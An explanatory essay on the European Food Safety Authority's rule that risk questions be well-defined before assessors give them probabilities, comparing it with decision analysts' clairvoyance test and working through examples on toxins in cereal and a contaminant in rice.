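# Requiring well-defined questions before assigning probabilities to risk conclusions

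## What a well-defined question is and why a probability needs one

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is the European Union agency that gives scientific advice on risks in the food chain, including pesticide residues, contaminants, animal diseases and plant pests. The scientists who write its assessments, called assessors, work out what the evidence supports and how much uncertainty remains. EFSA does not make the rules; decision-makers, chiefly the European Commission and the member states, ask the question and decide what to do about the answer.

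In 2018 EFSA told its assessors to express as much of their uncertainty as they can in numbers, preferably as probabilities. But they may attach a probability to a conclusion only if it is worded precisely enough that somebody could, at least in principle, find out whether it is true. Decision analysts use a similar check called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew every fact, past and future, could answer it without first asking what it means. Both checks are relevant wherever people quote probabilities of bad outcomes, including in the current argument over AI and "catastrophe".

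### Whose probability it is

Suppose a laboratory finds a mould toxin in breakfast cereal. Toxicologists have already set a tolerable daily intake for it, the amount a person can eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable harm. EFSA's assessors have to judge whether the mean daily intake among children aged 3 to 10 living in the EU was above that amount in 2025. They have test results from some supermarket boxes and a few national diet surveys. After reading all this, one assessor puts the probability at 5%.

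That 5% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how sure a particular assessor is of an answer, given what they know at the time. It is not the share of children who eat too much. The mean intake in 2025 either was above the limit or was not, and the 5% describes the assessor's knowledge of which is true. A colleague who knows the diet surveys better might give 12%, and both could be reasoning well. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the Scientific Opinion that explains EFSA's approach, write that there is no single "true" uncertainty for assessors to discover.

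Frequentist statisticians would not give the 5% at all, because they use probability only for things that vary, such as repeated coin tosses, and not for a fact that nobody happens to know. EFSA rejected that restriction in its draft *Guidance on Uncertainty in EFSA Scientific Assessment*, released for consultation in 2015, because it leaves assessors with no way to characterise many of the uncertainties they meet. To keep one person's 5% comparable with another's, assessors can compare it with a familiar chance, here that of rolling a 1 on a fair twenty-sided die.

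Writers who follow the economist Frank Knight also object that real uncertainty is unquantifiable by definition, and that probabilities make sense only when one can list every possible outcome. In the revised draft that its panels tested the following year, EFSA replied that Knight himself had allowed the term "subjective probability" for this kind of uncertainty. An assessor also doesn't need to list every possible outcome to judge whether one of them will occur. That outcome does have to be unambiguous, though, which is why the question must be well defined.

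### What a vague question does to the numbers

Suppose the Commission had asked whether children are eating too much of the toxin. One assessor takes this to mean the average child. Another takes it to mean heavy eaters, and looks at the 95th percentile of intake, which one child in twenty exceeds. A third takes it to mean even one child.

These readings can pull a single person's answer a long way apart with the evidence held fixed. Say an assessor's middle estimate is that mean intake was half the tolerable amount, with a 5% probability that it was above the whole of it. Say the uncertainty has the shape of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common choice for intakes, and that the 95th percentile is two and a half times the mean. The 95th percentile is then above the limit whenever the mean is above 1/2.5 = 0.4 of the limit. The bell curve has a spread of ln(2)/1.645 = 0.42, so the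 probability is

Φ(ln(0.5/0.4)/0.42) = Φ(0.53) ≈ 70%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For "any child at all", among tens of millions of children, the answer is close to 100%. So the assessor can honestly reply 5%, 70% or nearly 100% without changing a single belief about cereal.

If three such people were in a working group, their different probabilities would look like a disagreement about evidence. They may spend an afternoon re-reading the diet surveys when they actually disagree about what "much" means. If the chair averages the 5% and the 70%, the result of 37.5% answers neither person's question.

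Combining parts of an assessment also fails when their questions are not well defined. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), the short practical companion to the Opinion, gives an example. Assessors judge that there is less than a 10% probability that the concentration of a substance exceeds 10 mg/kg, and less than a 5% probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day. Intake is concentration times consumption, so it can exceed 2 mg a day only if at least one of the two exceeds its limit. The probability of that is below 10% + 5% = 15%, however the two uncertainties depend on each other. This calculation assumes that everyone had the same food in mind. If the chemists measured the substance per kilogram of dry cereal and the dietitians weighed the cereal with milk, the 15% refers to a product that is not the intake.

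Nobody can check the probabilities afterwards either. Suppose a thorough study later finds that mean intake in 2025 was 0.7 of the limit. This supports both the assessor who gave 5% for the average child and the one who gave 70% for the heavy eaters, whose intake would be 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75 times the limit. But if the record shows only their answers to "too much?", one of them looks badly wrong, and a reader can't tell which.

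Replacing a number with a word does not fix an ill-defined question. "Unlikely" leaves the question as unclear as "5%" does, and people also disagree about how unlikely "unlikely" is. In the Opinion, Benford and colleagues bar assessors from using "likely" and "unlikely" where they cannot give a probability, since readers would take the words for probability statements anyway.

### The rule and the hypothetical study

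EFSA's remedy is to require every question or quantity of interest to be well-defined, so that the true answer "could be determined, at least in principle". A quantity of interest is the number an assessment has to estimate, such as the mean intake above. Benford and colleagues set out this requirement in the 2018 Guidance, in a box listing the main elements of an uncertainty analysis. They explain that a question that is not well-defined is not a proper subject for scientific assessment, and that assessors cannot clearly express their uncertainty about its true answer. The later section on definitions also brings in agreement among assessors, calling a question well-defined if it could be determined in such a way that "assessors would be sure to ...". The requirement covers the assessment as a whole and any part that the assessors analyse separately.

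To find out whether it would agree, a working group is advised to name an experiment, study or procedure that would settle the matter with certainty. In the Opinion, Benford and colleagues call this study hypothetical. It can be as large as necessary, and nobody has to be able to carry it out, provided that it is feasible "in principle, at least conceptually". Their example is the mean body weight of the EU population at a specified point in time. No one will ever weigh every inhabitant at the same moment, but everyone can see that doing so and averaging the weights would settle the answer. The quantity is therefore well-defined, and an assessor can give a probability that it exceeds, say, 70 kg.

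The word "mean" matters in that example. Body weight varies among the hundreds of millions of people in the EU, so "the body weight of Europeans" has no single true value. The mean body weight does have a single true value, as does a stated percentile.

For a question to be well-defined, we must be able to say what finding the answer would involve, even if limits on money, time or logistics mean we could never do it. In the cereal case, a complete record of what every child ate in 2025 is out of reach, but that is no reason to refuse to give a probability, because probabilities are useful when evidence is incomplete. An assessor who refuses because "too much" could mean several things has a valid objection, and more data would not remove it.

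A well-defined question does not guarantee a probability. Benford and colleagues hold that without any relevant evidence, assessors can make no probability judgement and draw no scientific conclusion. Some experts may also have evidence and understand the question perfectly but still be unable to give even a rough range for the probability, in which case they have to report that it is unknown.

Some properties that EFSA assesses, such as genotoxicity (the ability to damage genetic material), are hard to picture as the result of any study. EFSA lets assessors define such a property by the official procedure for establishing it, which is one of the three forms of definition in the Guidance. Conclusions that scientists consider qualitative are not exempt. The Opinion argues that a well-defined qualitative conclusion is equivalent to the answer to a yes/no question, and that such an answer can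 be given a probability.

### From "sufficient information" to agreement

EFSA took about five years to arrive at this wording. It gave its Scientific Committee the task in 2013, published a draft in 2015 and held a public consultation on it, according to EFSA's 2017 *Pilot study on uncertainty analysis in EFSA Reasoned Opinions*, a trial on pesticide residue limits.

In the 2015 draft, EFSA wanted assessors and decision-makers to agree on a question that would have a precise answer "if sufficient information were available". It illustrated the need for this with the exchange rate of euros and dollars in 2016. That is too vague to look up, because it doesn't specify which dollars, the direction of conversion, the date or the exchange.

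The same draft later gives a second definition, closer to the final one. A quantity or proposition is well-defined if an appropriate observation could, at least in principle, determine it with certainty, even if nobody will ever be able to make that observation. EFSA illustrated this with betting. People can bet on the final score of a match because afterwards there is no doubt who won the bet. They cannot bet on whether it will be a "good game" unless they first agree on what that means. The draft calls the second kind of uncertainty "literally unquantifiable".

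Every EFSA panel and unit then tested the draft on at least one assessment during a year-long trial. The trial version kept both the phrase about sufficient information and the bet, and EFSA added an instruction to frame the question as a "determinable outcome", one that people could in principle observe or measure and would recognise without ambiguity if it occurred. The trial produced a long list of objections to quantifying uncertainty, such as that subjectivity is unscientific or that qualitative conclusions cannot have probabilities. In the replies it published in 2018, EFSA repeatedly relied on the definition, arguing that experts can give a probability for any well-defined conclusion and that all EFSA conclusions should be well-defined.

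The final Guidance, which the Scientific Committee adopted in November 2017, replaced the phrase about information with the test of agreement. A likely reason appears in the Opinion, where Benford and colleagues concede that it is difficult to make different people understand a question in precisely the same way. They require only that the people involved accept the same hypothetical study as decisive, which is easier to verify. This is an improvement in practice, because a working group can quickly establish whether its members would accept the same study, but could argue indefinitely about whether a precise answer would exist given enough information.

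### The clairvoyant

Decision analysts had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of the field, described a test in "Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise" (1988). He imagined a clairvoyant who knows the future and has access to "all future newspapers, readings of physical devices, or any other determinable quantity". An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it occurred, and a quantity is well defined if the clairvoyant could state its value. In his later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant knows everything measurable, past, present and future, but has no judgement. Even a clairvoyant who knows every child's intake to the microgram therefore can't say whether the cereal is safe without being told what "safe" means.

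The device is older than that article. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein used it in "Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis" (1975), which describes how to interview experts to obtain probabilities. Before asking for any number, the interviewer checks that a clairvoyant could supply the value without requesting clarification. Their example of a question that fails is the price of wheat in a given year, because the clairvoyant would need to know what kind of wheat, on what date and at which exchange. EFSA's later example about euros and dollars is nearly the same.

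EFSA's rule resembles the clairvoyance test, but its citations don't show that it came from there. The reference list of the 2018 Guidance contains only EFSA documents. The two earlier drafts cite Bruno de Finetti and Peter Walley, theorists of subjective and imprecise probability, where they define the term, and they explain it using bets. The Opinion cites no decision analyst where it introduces the hypothetical study. The resemblance is easy to explain, since decision analysts also treat probability as a person's degree of belief, and anyone who does so has to say what the belief is about.

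Most questions get the same result from both checks. "High consumer", "safe" and "good game" fail, while the mean body weight passes. The checks differ in who judges. Under EFSA's rule, the assessors do, joined by the decision-makers when the question is the main one of the assessment. The clairvoyant is an outsider who shares none of the group's habits and would ask what "high consumer" means. Panel members who have used the term among themselves for twenty years may all agree at once on the study that would count such people, and never notice that the Commission's lawyers mean something else by it.

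### A question on which they part

The two tests can give different results for a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that in the cereal case the EU had no legal limit for the toxin in 2025. A counterfactual question would be whether children's mean intake that year would have been below the tolerable amount if a stated limit had been in force from 1 January.

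Howard's clairvoyant has every newspaper and every instrument reading, but the limit was not in force in 2025, so no record shows what would have happened that year if it had been. On a strict reading, the clairvoyant cannot answer the question, and the question fails the test however it is worded.

EFSA's rule is less strict. Benford and colleagues' Guidance lets assessors define a quantity under stated conditions, "status quo or with specified management actions", which can include actions nobody has taken. The question is well-defined if the assessors agree on a study that would settle it, such as a hypothetical trial that randomly assigns the limit to some regions of the EU.

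One can doubt whether it should. The trial would measure what a limit does in the regions and the year of the trial, but the question was about 2025. To measure the limit's effect in 2025 exactly, the assessors would need a second copy of the EU in that year, and it is unclear whether such a study is feasible even conceptually. Their agreement treats the trial result as a good enough substitute. A defender of the clairvoyant could instead grant the clairvoyant knowledge of causes as well as events, so that he or she can work out what the limit would have done. Howard's phrase "any other determinable quantity" neither clearly allows this nor rules it out.

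Decision-makers usually want to compare acting with not acting, and only one of the two will ever happen. Applied strictly, the clairvoyance test would reject the question about the option not taken. An analyst can avoid this by stipulating the choice in the question ("given that the limit is in force, what will mean intake be?"). That keeps the wording clear, but it does not produce an observation of the option not taken. EFSA's version handles such comparisons better, although it depends on what a particular group is willing to accept.

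### How strict the rule should be

Benford and colleagues write in the EFSA Opinion that subjective probability "is not appropriate" if assessors cannot specify a question in a well-defined way. They also doubt whether any scientific assessment is appropriate in such a case, since the scientific method relies on well-defined concepts.

Decision analysts tend to be less strict. They hold that nothing outside a formal system such as arithmetic is ever completely defined, and they use the clairvoyance test to find out whether a definition is clear enough for the decision at hand. EFSA's own example, the mean body weight of the EU population, supports this view. One could still ask whether the population includes citizens living abroad or tourists present on the day, and whether people are weighed with their shoes on. But suppose the answers replaced 1% of the people counted with others who were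 on average 10 kg heavier. The mean would rise by 0.1 kg, which would not change any food limit.

EFSA's texts are less absolute than the hard conclusion suggests. In the Guidance, Benford and colleagues write that ambiguity in a definition adds extra uncertainty and makes evaluation more difficult, which treats clarity as a matter of degree. They want wording that is unambiguous "as far as possible". This is in some tension with the flat statement in the Opinion, and the cereal numbers suggest where to draw the line. The group can work out the probability under each reading that a sensible person might still adopt. If the results are 5% and 6%, the remaining vagueness is harmless and the group can move on. If they are 5% and 70%, and a ban depends on the difference, the group should not issue a probability under that wording.

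An assessor can get a probability from a vague question by giving each of its possible meanings a weight and averaging over them, and equal weights produce the 37.5% from before. But the weights then express a guess about what the Commission meant, and the assessor can ask the Commission. For a similar reason, EFSA's 2015 draft placed uncertainty about the framing of a question outside the scope of uncertainty analysis and told assessors to take it back to the decision-makers.

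The second half of the claim, that science itself should not deal with ill-defined questions, is harder to defend. Researchers have often worked productively with concepts they could not yet define, such as "gene" and "species", and sharpened the definitions as they learned more. EFSA also accepts open requests that no hypothetical study could settle, such as a review of what scientists know about the welfare of chickens, but it requires the conclusions to be well-defined statements. Read this way, the claim is about which findings assessors may give a decision-maker, and it is hard to see how a decision-maker could use an ill-defined one.

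## Agreeing with the decision-maker on what is being asked

Most of EFSA's questions come from the European Commission, the European Parliament or a member state, although EFSA can also set itself a task. Each request contains terms of reference, in which the decision-maker sets out what the assessment must answer. Officials write these with their own problem in mind, and they may not be well-defined when they reach the assessors. For example, "Assess the risk to children from the toxin in breakfast cereal" does not specify which children, which year or what would count as a risk.

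### Who has to agree

Assessors can't fix an ill-defined request by themselves. In the Opinion, Benford and colleagues require assessors and decision-makers to agree on the hypothetical study that would settle an assessment's main question. For questions about parts of the assessment, the assessors need only agree among themselves.

The Commission will act on the main answer, so its officials and the scientists have to understand it the same way. But only the working group uses the answer to "how many milligrams of toxin were there in a kilogram of cereal as sold?", so it doesn't matter if a Commission lawyer would have worded that question differently.

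Clarifying ambiguous wording with the officials can take several rounds, and EFSA tries to do most of this early. According to *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2023), staff clarify the terms of reference with the requestor before EFSA accepts the mandate. The assessors must then write a protocol, a plan that sets out the questions and methods, before the assessment starts. EFSA requires a protocol for every "generic" mandate, meaning one that is not part of authorising a product.

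The protocol also limits the assessors' freedom to change the question. If the group agreed to look at heavy eaters but the diet surveys turn out to have too little data on them, the group can still switch to the average child. It has to report and explain the change, though, and may need the Commission's agreement.

### One question or several

Assessors can answer the main question as a whole or split it into parts. In the cereal case, they could read all the evidence and directly judge the probability that mean intake was above the tolerable amount. They could also judge concentration and consumption separately and multiply the two, or assess every input to the calculation separately.

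Splitting the question into parts takes more work, but people are bad at combining several probabilities in their heads, and a calculation does it more reliably. Splitting also lets chemists judge the concentration and dietitians judge the consumption. In the Guidance, Benford and colleagues advise separating out the parts with the largest uncertainties, leaving the small ones for a collective judgement at the end, and deciding in advance how the parts will fit together.

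More and colleagues illustrate this with an invented mandate on chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, in food. Assessors turn its single term of reference into one main question about the risk to human health. They divide that into sub-questions about which harmful effects the chemicals have, how the effects depend on dose, how much people take in, and how the intake compares with the harmful doses. They then split the intake question into how much of the chemicals the food contains and how much of the food people eat. They stop when they reach the level at which they need to summarise evidence, or when the data run out.

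Sometimes a split shows that a request contained two different questions. In another invented mandate, the Commission asks about high-pressure processing, which uses pressure to kill microbes in food. One question is how much the treatment reduces a pathogen in milk in a laboratory. Another is how much using it at a particular step in milk production would change the probability that older people in the EU get listeriosis, compared with no treatment. A large reduction in the laboratory might barely change older people's risk if almost none of their listeriosis cases come from milk.

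Assessors also replace questions with easier ones. For example, they often estimate how many people exceed a safe intake when the decision-maker wants to know how many will fall ill. Benford and colleagues want assessors to treat the gap between the two as part of the uncertainty, unless the decision-makers agree that they can act on the easier answer as it stands.

### A review of 700 assessments

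EFSA staff found it hard to turn a mandate into questions that science can answer. When EFSA tried out a draft framework for protocols on 21 mandates in 2020 and 2021, users asked for clearer advice on this step. Staff on 13 of the mandates completed a survey and rated the framework 2.3 out of 5 for user-friendliness.

EFSA had meanwhile hired Risk Sciences International to study the problem, which led to *Problem Formulation for EFSA Scientific Assessments* (2022). "Problem formulation" is the usual name for turning a request into a set of questions. The firm screened the scientific assessments published in the EFSA Journal in 2019 and 2020, read more than 700 of them in full, and sorted their questions and sub-questions into types, starting from a classification drafted by EFSA. It also searched the literature for advice on problem formulation and found 40 relevant documents. Of these,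 26 dealt with genetically modified organisms or environmental risk, so most of EFSA's other fields had little to draw on.

The reviewers ended up with a longer classification and a common vocabulary. They concluded that the questions, from plant pests to food additives, draw on the same five elements in varying combinations, for which they proposed the acronym APRIO:

- the agent, which can cause an effect
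- the pathway by which it reaches whatever it affects
- the receptor, which experiences the effect
- the intervention, a deliberate measure to change the exposure or its consequences
- the output, which is the form the answer will take

Their framework has three steps: translate the mandate into assessment questions, define the sub-questions and how they relate, and choose the general approach for the methods. In the 2023 guidance, More and colleagues adopted APRIO as a recommendation, so assessors do not have to use it.

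The review sorted questions by type and did not check whether a hypothetical study could settle them, so it doesn't show how many of the 700 assessments would pass EFSA's own rule. Using APRIO doesn't guarantee a pass either. For the cereal, the agent is the toxin, the pathway is eating breakfast cereal, the receptor is children aged 3 to 10 in the EU, and there is no intervention. If the output is "the probability that mean daily intake was above the tolerable amount", the question is nearly well-defined. If the output is "the level of risk", all five slots are filled but nobody could settle the question. APRIO also doesn't require a year. The form helps a group notice what is missing, but the group still has to apply the 2018 test afterwards.

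EFSA does not appear to have revised that test by 2026. More and colleagues refer to the 2018 documents for uncertainty analysis. EFSA's online tutorial, *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance*, still teaches the requirement, and the milestones on its topic page, *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, include no new version. A revision is still possible, because the July agenda for EFSA's *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026) includes a preliminary evaluation of existing guidance documents for possible updating, though it does not name them.

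### Open and incomplete requests

Some requests don't contain a specific question. The Commission may ask for a review of the literature on the toxin in cereals because it doesn't yet know what it should worry about. In that case, only the conclusions have to be well-defined. "Oat cereals deserve attention" is too vague, but the assessors could attach a probability to "The mean concentration of the toxin in oat cereals sold in the EU in 2025 was higher than in maize cereals."

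A single mandate can need both treatments. In 2017, EFSA assessed the slaughter of pregnant livestock in *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*, one of the trial cases for the draft guidance. For two of the terms of reference, the assessors obtained expert judgements and quantified the uncertainty statistically. They answered the rest by appraising the literature.

More often, the request has a subject but doesn't specify which estimate the decision-maker wants. In that case, Benford and colleagues tell assessors to provide several estimates, for example for different percentiles of the population, each with its own uncertainty, and let the decision-makers choose which to act on.

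In the cereal example, the earlier assumptions still apply, and the middle estimate of mean intake is half the tolerable amount. If intake also follows a lognormal distribution across children, the other percentiles can be calculated.

| Intake in question | Multiple of the mean | Probability it was above the tolerable amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 5% |
| 75th percentile | 1.25 | 13% |
| 90th percentile | 1.93 | 47% |
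| 95th percentile | 2.50 | 70% |
| 99th percentile | 4.06 | 95% |

The extra rows take the assessors almost no extra work, because they all come from the same evidence. The Commission can then decide how many children it wants to protect, which isn't a scientific question. But officials who pick a row after seeing the numbers can pick the convenient one. It is better for assessors and officials to agree beforehand on which estimate is needed, where possible, and to keep the table for cases where the officials can't say.

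### When the law wants a yes or a no

For many products, the law requires a yes-or-no answer. An official deciding whether to authorise a food additive can't answer with a probability such as 93%. EU food law also refers to "ensuring" protection from harm, which Benford and colleagues interpret as requiring some degree of certainty, since complete certainty is never possible.

Their solution is practical certainty, a probability close enough to 100% or 0% for the decision. Once it is clear what probability counts as practically certain, the assessors can state a conclusion without a number, as long as their analysis shows that the conclusion reaches that level and they document this, for instance in an annex. If it does not reach that level, they report the uncertainty in numbers or, where the law rules that out, write that they "cannot conclude".

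Decision-makers set the required level of certainty, or at least agree to it. Assessors have no special knowledge of how much certainty is enough, because that depends on the consequences of a mistake in either direction. For the same reason, decision-makers often can't name a level in advance. Assessors can then give results for several levels and leave the choice for later.

For regulated products such as pesticides, officials and assessors usually agree on the question once, when they write the standard procedure. For example, toxicologists commonly divide a dose that did no harm in animals by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. Whoever develops or revises such a procedure is supposed to check that it gives enough protection, often enough, to satisfy the decision-makers. An assessor who then follows the procedure and finds nothing unusual in the case can give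 an unqualified answer without further analysis.

With the same evidence, the published answer depends on which row and which level of practical certainty the Commission chooses. Suppose it sets the level at 90% in the cereal case. The assessors are 95% sure that mean intake was not above the tolerable amount, so they answer no for the mean. They are 95% sure that intake at the 99th percentile was above it, so they answer yes for that row. They cannot conclude on the three rows in between. If the Commission sets the level at 99%, they cannot conclude on any row.

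### Does whoever fixes the question fix the answer?

Critics in science studies, the field that examines how scientists work and how their advice is used, would not be surprised by that last result. Ragnar Lofstedt and Frederic Bouder, who research risk regulation, reviewed this criticism in *Evidence based Uncertainty analysis* (2017), a comment on EFSA's drafts. They report that the sociologist Brian Wynne argued in 1992 that risk assessment began as a way to analyse well-defined problems. When analysts apply it to sprawling problems such as climate change, he argued, they leave out what is complex or ambiguous, and so discard uncertainties before anyone has investigated them. Lofstedt and Bouder also quote Erik Millstone, who accused regulators of "concealing key non-scientific assumptions" behind a narrow consensus.

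Lofstedt and Bouder fear that publishing more about uncertainty will lower officials' confidence in scientific advice and encourage those who want to regulate based on hazard and precaution instead of risk. They draw partly on 51 interviews with policy makers and regulators.

Andy Stirling, whose Knightian objections to probability EFSA answered in the Opinion, also responded to the problem of framing. In "Keep it complex" (2010), he urged advisers to give "plural and conditional" advice that shows how the answer changes with the assumptions behind it, instead of a single verdict.

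EFSA's rule can ensure that a question is clear, but a clear question may still be the wrong one. Suppose, in the cereal case, that the Commission asks only about toxin from breakfast cereal, and children get as much again from bread. If the uncertainty about the total is proportionally as wide, the middle estimate of total mean intake equals the tolerable amount, and the probability that mean intake exceeded that amount is 50%, against 5% for cereal alone. The questions about cereal and about total intake are both well-defined. A study that recorded every bowl of cereal would settle the Commission's question with certainty, but it would not show whether the children's total intake was over the limit.

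EFSA replies by pointing to its division of roles, in which assessors characterise the uncertainty and decision-makers resolve its impact on the decision. The principle comes from the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, and EU food law divides the work in a similar way. Benford and colleagues defend the division by arguing that weighing the science against economics, law and social values takes skills that toxicologists don't have. Assessors also refer doubts about framing back to the decision-makers. On this view, decision-makers should frame the question because framing involves values, as the critics say.

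This is a fairly good reply to Millstone. Once the published question includes the words "from breakfast cereal only", the assumption is no longer concealed, and anyone who objects to it knows who is responsible. It is a weaker reply to Wynne, because the division of roles determines who chooses the question but does not ensure that they choose a good one, and it does not require the agreement of the children's parents. EFSA can consult the public on a draft protocol, but it can also keep the protocol internal until it publishes the final assessment.

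The assessors do some of the framing too. They choose the sub-questions among themselves and, in an open mandate, the statements to draw conclusions about. They can also leave out a route of exposure that they expect to matter little. More and colleagues accept that problem formulation "entails a level of subjectivity". Their safeguard is to document the choices, and they remark that the reasons for leaving something out may matter more than the reasons for including it. This helps readers who check the documentation, but assessors can only document omissions they noticed.

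The several-estimates rule comes closest to what Stirling asked for. A table of five percentiles, with and without bread, would show the Commission how much the answer depends on the question. But Benford and colleagues call for several estimates only when the request is imprecise. If the Commission asks precisely for mean intake from cereal, the rule doesn't require a second estimate, even though a precise question can be too narrow as easily as a vague one. An assessor who suspects this should raise it while the terms of reference can still change. If the officials keep their wording, the assessor can answer the question as asked and report the figure that includes bread beside it.

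## Writing the definition of an event or quantity

Once officials and assessors know what they want to find out, someone has to write it as a question. Section 10 of the 2018 Guidance covers this step in about a page. EFSA's Scientific Committee judged the Guidance still valid in a preliminary review in July 2026. The instructions are harder to follow than to read, so an example helps.

Suppose the Commission asks, "Is contaminant X in rice a concern for children?" X is a hypothetical metal that builds up in the kidneys over many years. Toxicologists have set its reference dose, the general name for limits such as the tolerable daily intake, at 0.5 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight per day.

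### Taking out "concern"

Benford and colleagues tell assessors to check a draft word by word for ambiguous terms, such as "high", and terms that imply a decision that belongs to officials, such as "safe" or "negligible". Assessors should define these terms or replace them, with numbers where appropriate.

"Concern" has the second fault. Suppose a complete record showed that one child in 200 takes in more X than the reference dose. A toxicologist might call that a concern and an official dealing with more serious food problems might not, though neither would be wrong about the rice. "Negligible" is similar, because it means both that a risk is small and that people may ignore it. Assessors can estimate how small the risk is, but if they write "negligible" they also make the Commission's decision, probably without noticing.

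The assessors could ask "Do children with a high intake of X from rice exceed the reference dose?" This question still involves policy, because whoever set the reference dose had to decide how far below the harmful doses it should lie. But they decided that before anyone looked at the rice data, and they published the number, so people who disagree know what to object to.

Writing "0.5 µg" is better than writing "the reference dose". If EFSA lowered the reference dose in 2028, the answer to "Do they exceed the reference dose?" could change even if the children's intake did not. The drawback is that the question then covers only intake, so the assessors have to report separately any doubt about whether 0.5 µg is the right limit.

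### Choosing the type of target

The draft still contains the word "high" because intake varies from child to child. In the Opinion, Benford and colleagues sort the possible targets of an assessment into four types, because assessors have to express their uncertainty about each type differently.

| Type | Example for X in rice | What the assessors provide |
|---|---|---|
| Non-variable quantity | The mean concentration of X in rice sold in the EU in 2025 | A probability distribution over its possible values |
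| Variable quantity | The intake of X by individual children | A statistical model of the variation, and a distribution for each parameter of the model |
| Yes/no question | Whether that mean concentration was above 100 µg/kg | One probability |
| Question with several answers | Which organ X damages at the lowest dose | A probability for every answer |

They write "non-variable" instead of "fixed" so that nobody thinks the value is known.

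A question with several possible answers is well defined only if the answers don't overlap. Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 60% probability that X damages the kidneys and a 50% probability that it weakens the bones. Both numbers make sense, since X may do both. But as answers to "Which effect does X have?" they add up to 110%. Benford and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into a series of yes/no questions, or asking only about the category that matters most for the decision.

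Variable quantities are the hardest to define. Children's intake of X differs from child to child, so it has no single true value, and assessors first have to choose a number that describes the whole group, such as the mean or a percentile. Otherwise "there is a 5% probability that intake is above 0.5 µg" could mean that 5% of children have an intake above 0.5 µg, or that the assessors see a 5% chance that the mean intake is above it.

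The choice of percentile determines how many children can exceed the dose before the answer becomes "yes". The 95th percentile of intake is above 0.5 µg exactly when more than 5% of the children have intakes above 0.5 µg. The EU has about 28 million children aged 3 to 9, so if officials choose the 95th percentile, the answer is "no" as long as fewer than 1.4 million children exceed the dose. If they choose the 99.9th percentile, the limit is 28,000.

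They also have to decide what the percentile is a percentile of. In its advice on communicating uncertainty, EFSA describes a 2007 assessment of carbendazim, a fungicide, in apples and apple products eaten by toddlers in the UK. The assessors simulated 10,000 "toddler-days" and estimated that intake went above the safe level on 10 of them. This is 0.1% of days, which comes to 0.365 days per toddler per year. If the same few toddlers exceed the level every day, 0.1% of toddlers are affected. If no toddler exceeds it more than once a year, 36.5% are. If each day is an independent draw, the share of toddlers who exceed it at least once in a year is

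1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%

The toddler-day is a sensible unit for a poison that acts within hours, but X builds up over years. The rice question should therefore use each child's average intake over a long period: "Is the 95th percentile of children's average daily intake of X from rice above 0.5 µg per kilogram of body weight?"

### Why there is no "qualitative" type

Benford and colleagues did not add a fifth type for the many scientific conclusions that are not numerical, because they treat any well-defined conclusion as the answer to a yes/no question. For example, "X damages the kidneys of rats that eat 5 mg per kilogram of body weight every day for two years" is well defined once somebody has said what counts as damage.

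EFSA's animal welfare experts use this approach. In the 2026 opinion *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, they gave a certainty range of above 50%, above 66% or above 90% to each of selected conclusions for which they had found little evidence. In *The use of high expansion foam for stunning and killing*, experts gave their certainty about a question rephrased to refer to a well-defined quantity.

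Rephrasing a conclusion so that it can be checked can lose part of what it was about. Suppose the experts want to conclude that turkeys suffer when farmers keep them too close together. A version that someone could check is "In 2025, a larger share of turkeys were lame at slaughter age on EU farms with more than 60 kg of turkey per square metre than on other EU farms." With a definition of "lame", this is a good yes/no question, but it doesn't mention suffering, and a bird can suffer without being lame. The argument that there are no qualitative questions is correct for conclusions that are already well-defined, but it doesn't show that every conclusion worth drawing can be made well-defined. The turkey experts themselves described the uncertainty only in words, without ranges, for the parts of their work that described farming practices and selected the main welfare problems.

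### Adding time, population and conditions

The Guidance describes three forms of definition. For a quantity, assessors specify the measure, such as the 95th percentile, along with the time, the population or place, and the conditions. For an event or a state, they specify what must be present or absent, along with the same details. They can also define the target as the result of an established study, procedure or calculation, though this raises other problems.

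The rice question takes the first form. Its population is children aged 3 to 9 living in the EU, and its time is 2027. Conditions matter because officials usually want to know what a rule would change. If the legal limit for X in rice is 100 µg/kg and the Commission is considering halving it, the assessors need two questions that are identical except for the limit.

The phrase "with the limit of 100 µg/kg in force" is still ambiguous, because some sellers break the law. It could mean that all sellers comply, or that only as many comply as do now. The choice can make a large difference. In *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have acute effects*, Craig, Dujardin and colleagues (2020) assessed Europeans' combined exposure to pesticides that affect the nervous system. When they repeated the calculation for one group of pesticides without the food samples that were clearly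 over the legal limits, the estimated exposure at the top of the range fell by a factor of three to five. So the rice question should state which level of compliance it assumes.

For the second form, the assessors have to define the state. Jeger, Bragard and colleagues (2017), in *Pest risk assessment of Radopholus similis for the EU territory*, did this for the burrowing nematode, a microscopic worm that lives in plant roots. They counted a consignment as infested if it contained one infested plant. They defined the territory as the EU without the Canary Islands and a few other places, and wrote out four sets of conditions: the current rules, the current rules without those aimed at this nematode, stricter rules, and the current rules with 2°C of warming. Readers therefore don't have to guess what the estimates mean. For small ornamental plants that the nematode rules don't cover, the middle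 estimate under the current rules was about 300 infested consignments a year, with a 50% probability that the true number was between 60 and 1,200.

Their definitions still have weaknesses. "Consignment" means a pack of plants in the part on entry into the EU, but a greenhouse's whole production in the part on spread. They say so, but a reader who remembers only the word could easily compare two numbers that count different things. Their definition of "infested" also treats one infested plant the same as a thousand. That is reasonable for their purpose, because they assumed that a single infested pack could infest a whole greenhouse, but it would be a poor definition for estimating crop losses.

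A paraphrase can change what a probability refers to. EFSA's communication advice uses this assessment as an example but describes nematodes in "greenhouse tulips". Jeger and colleagues assessed tropical and subtropical ornamental plants, so their probabilities don't apply to tulips.

### Checking the remaining words

Even after removing the obviously vague terms from the rice question, a writer who checks it word by word will find several choices still to make about the seemingly clear words that remain.

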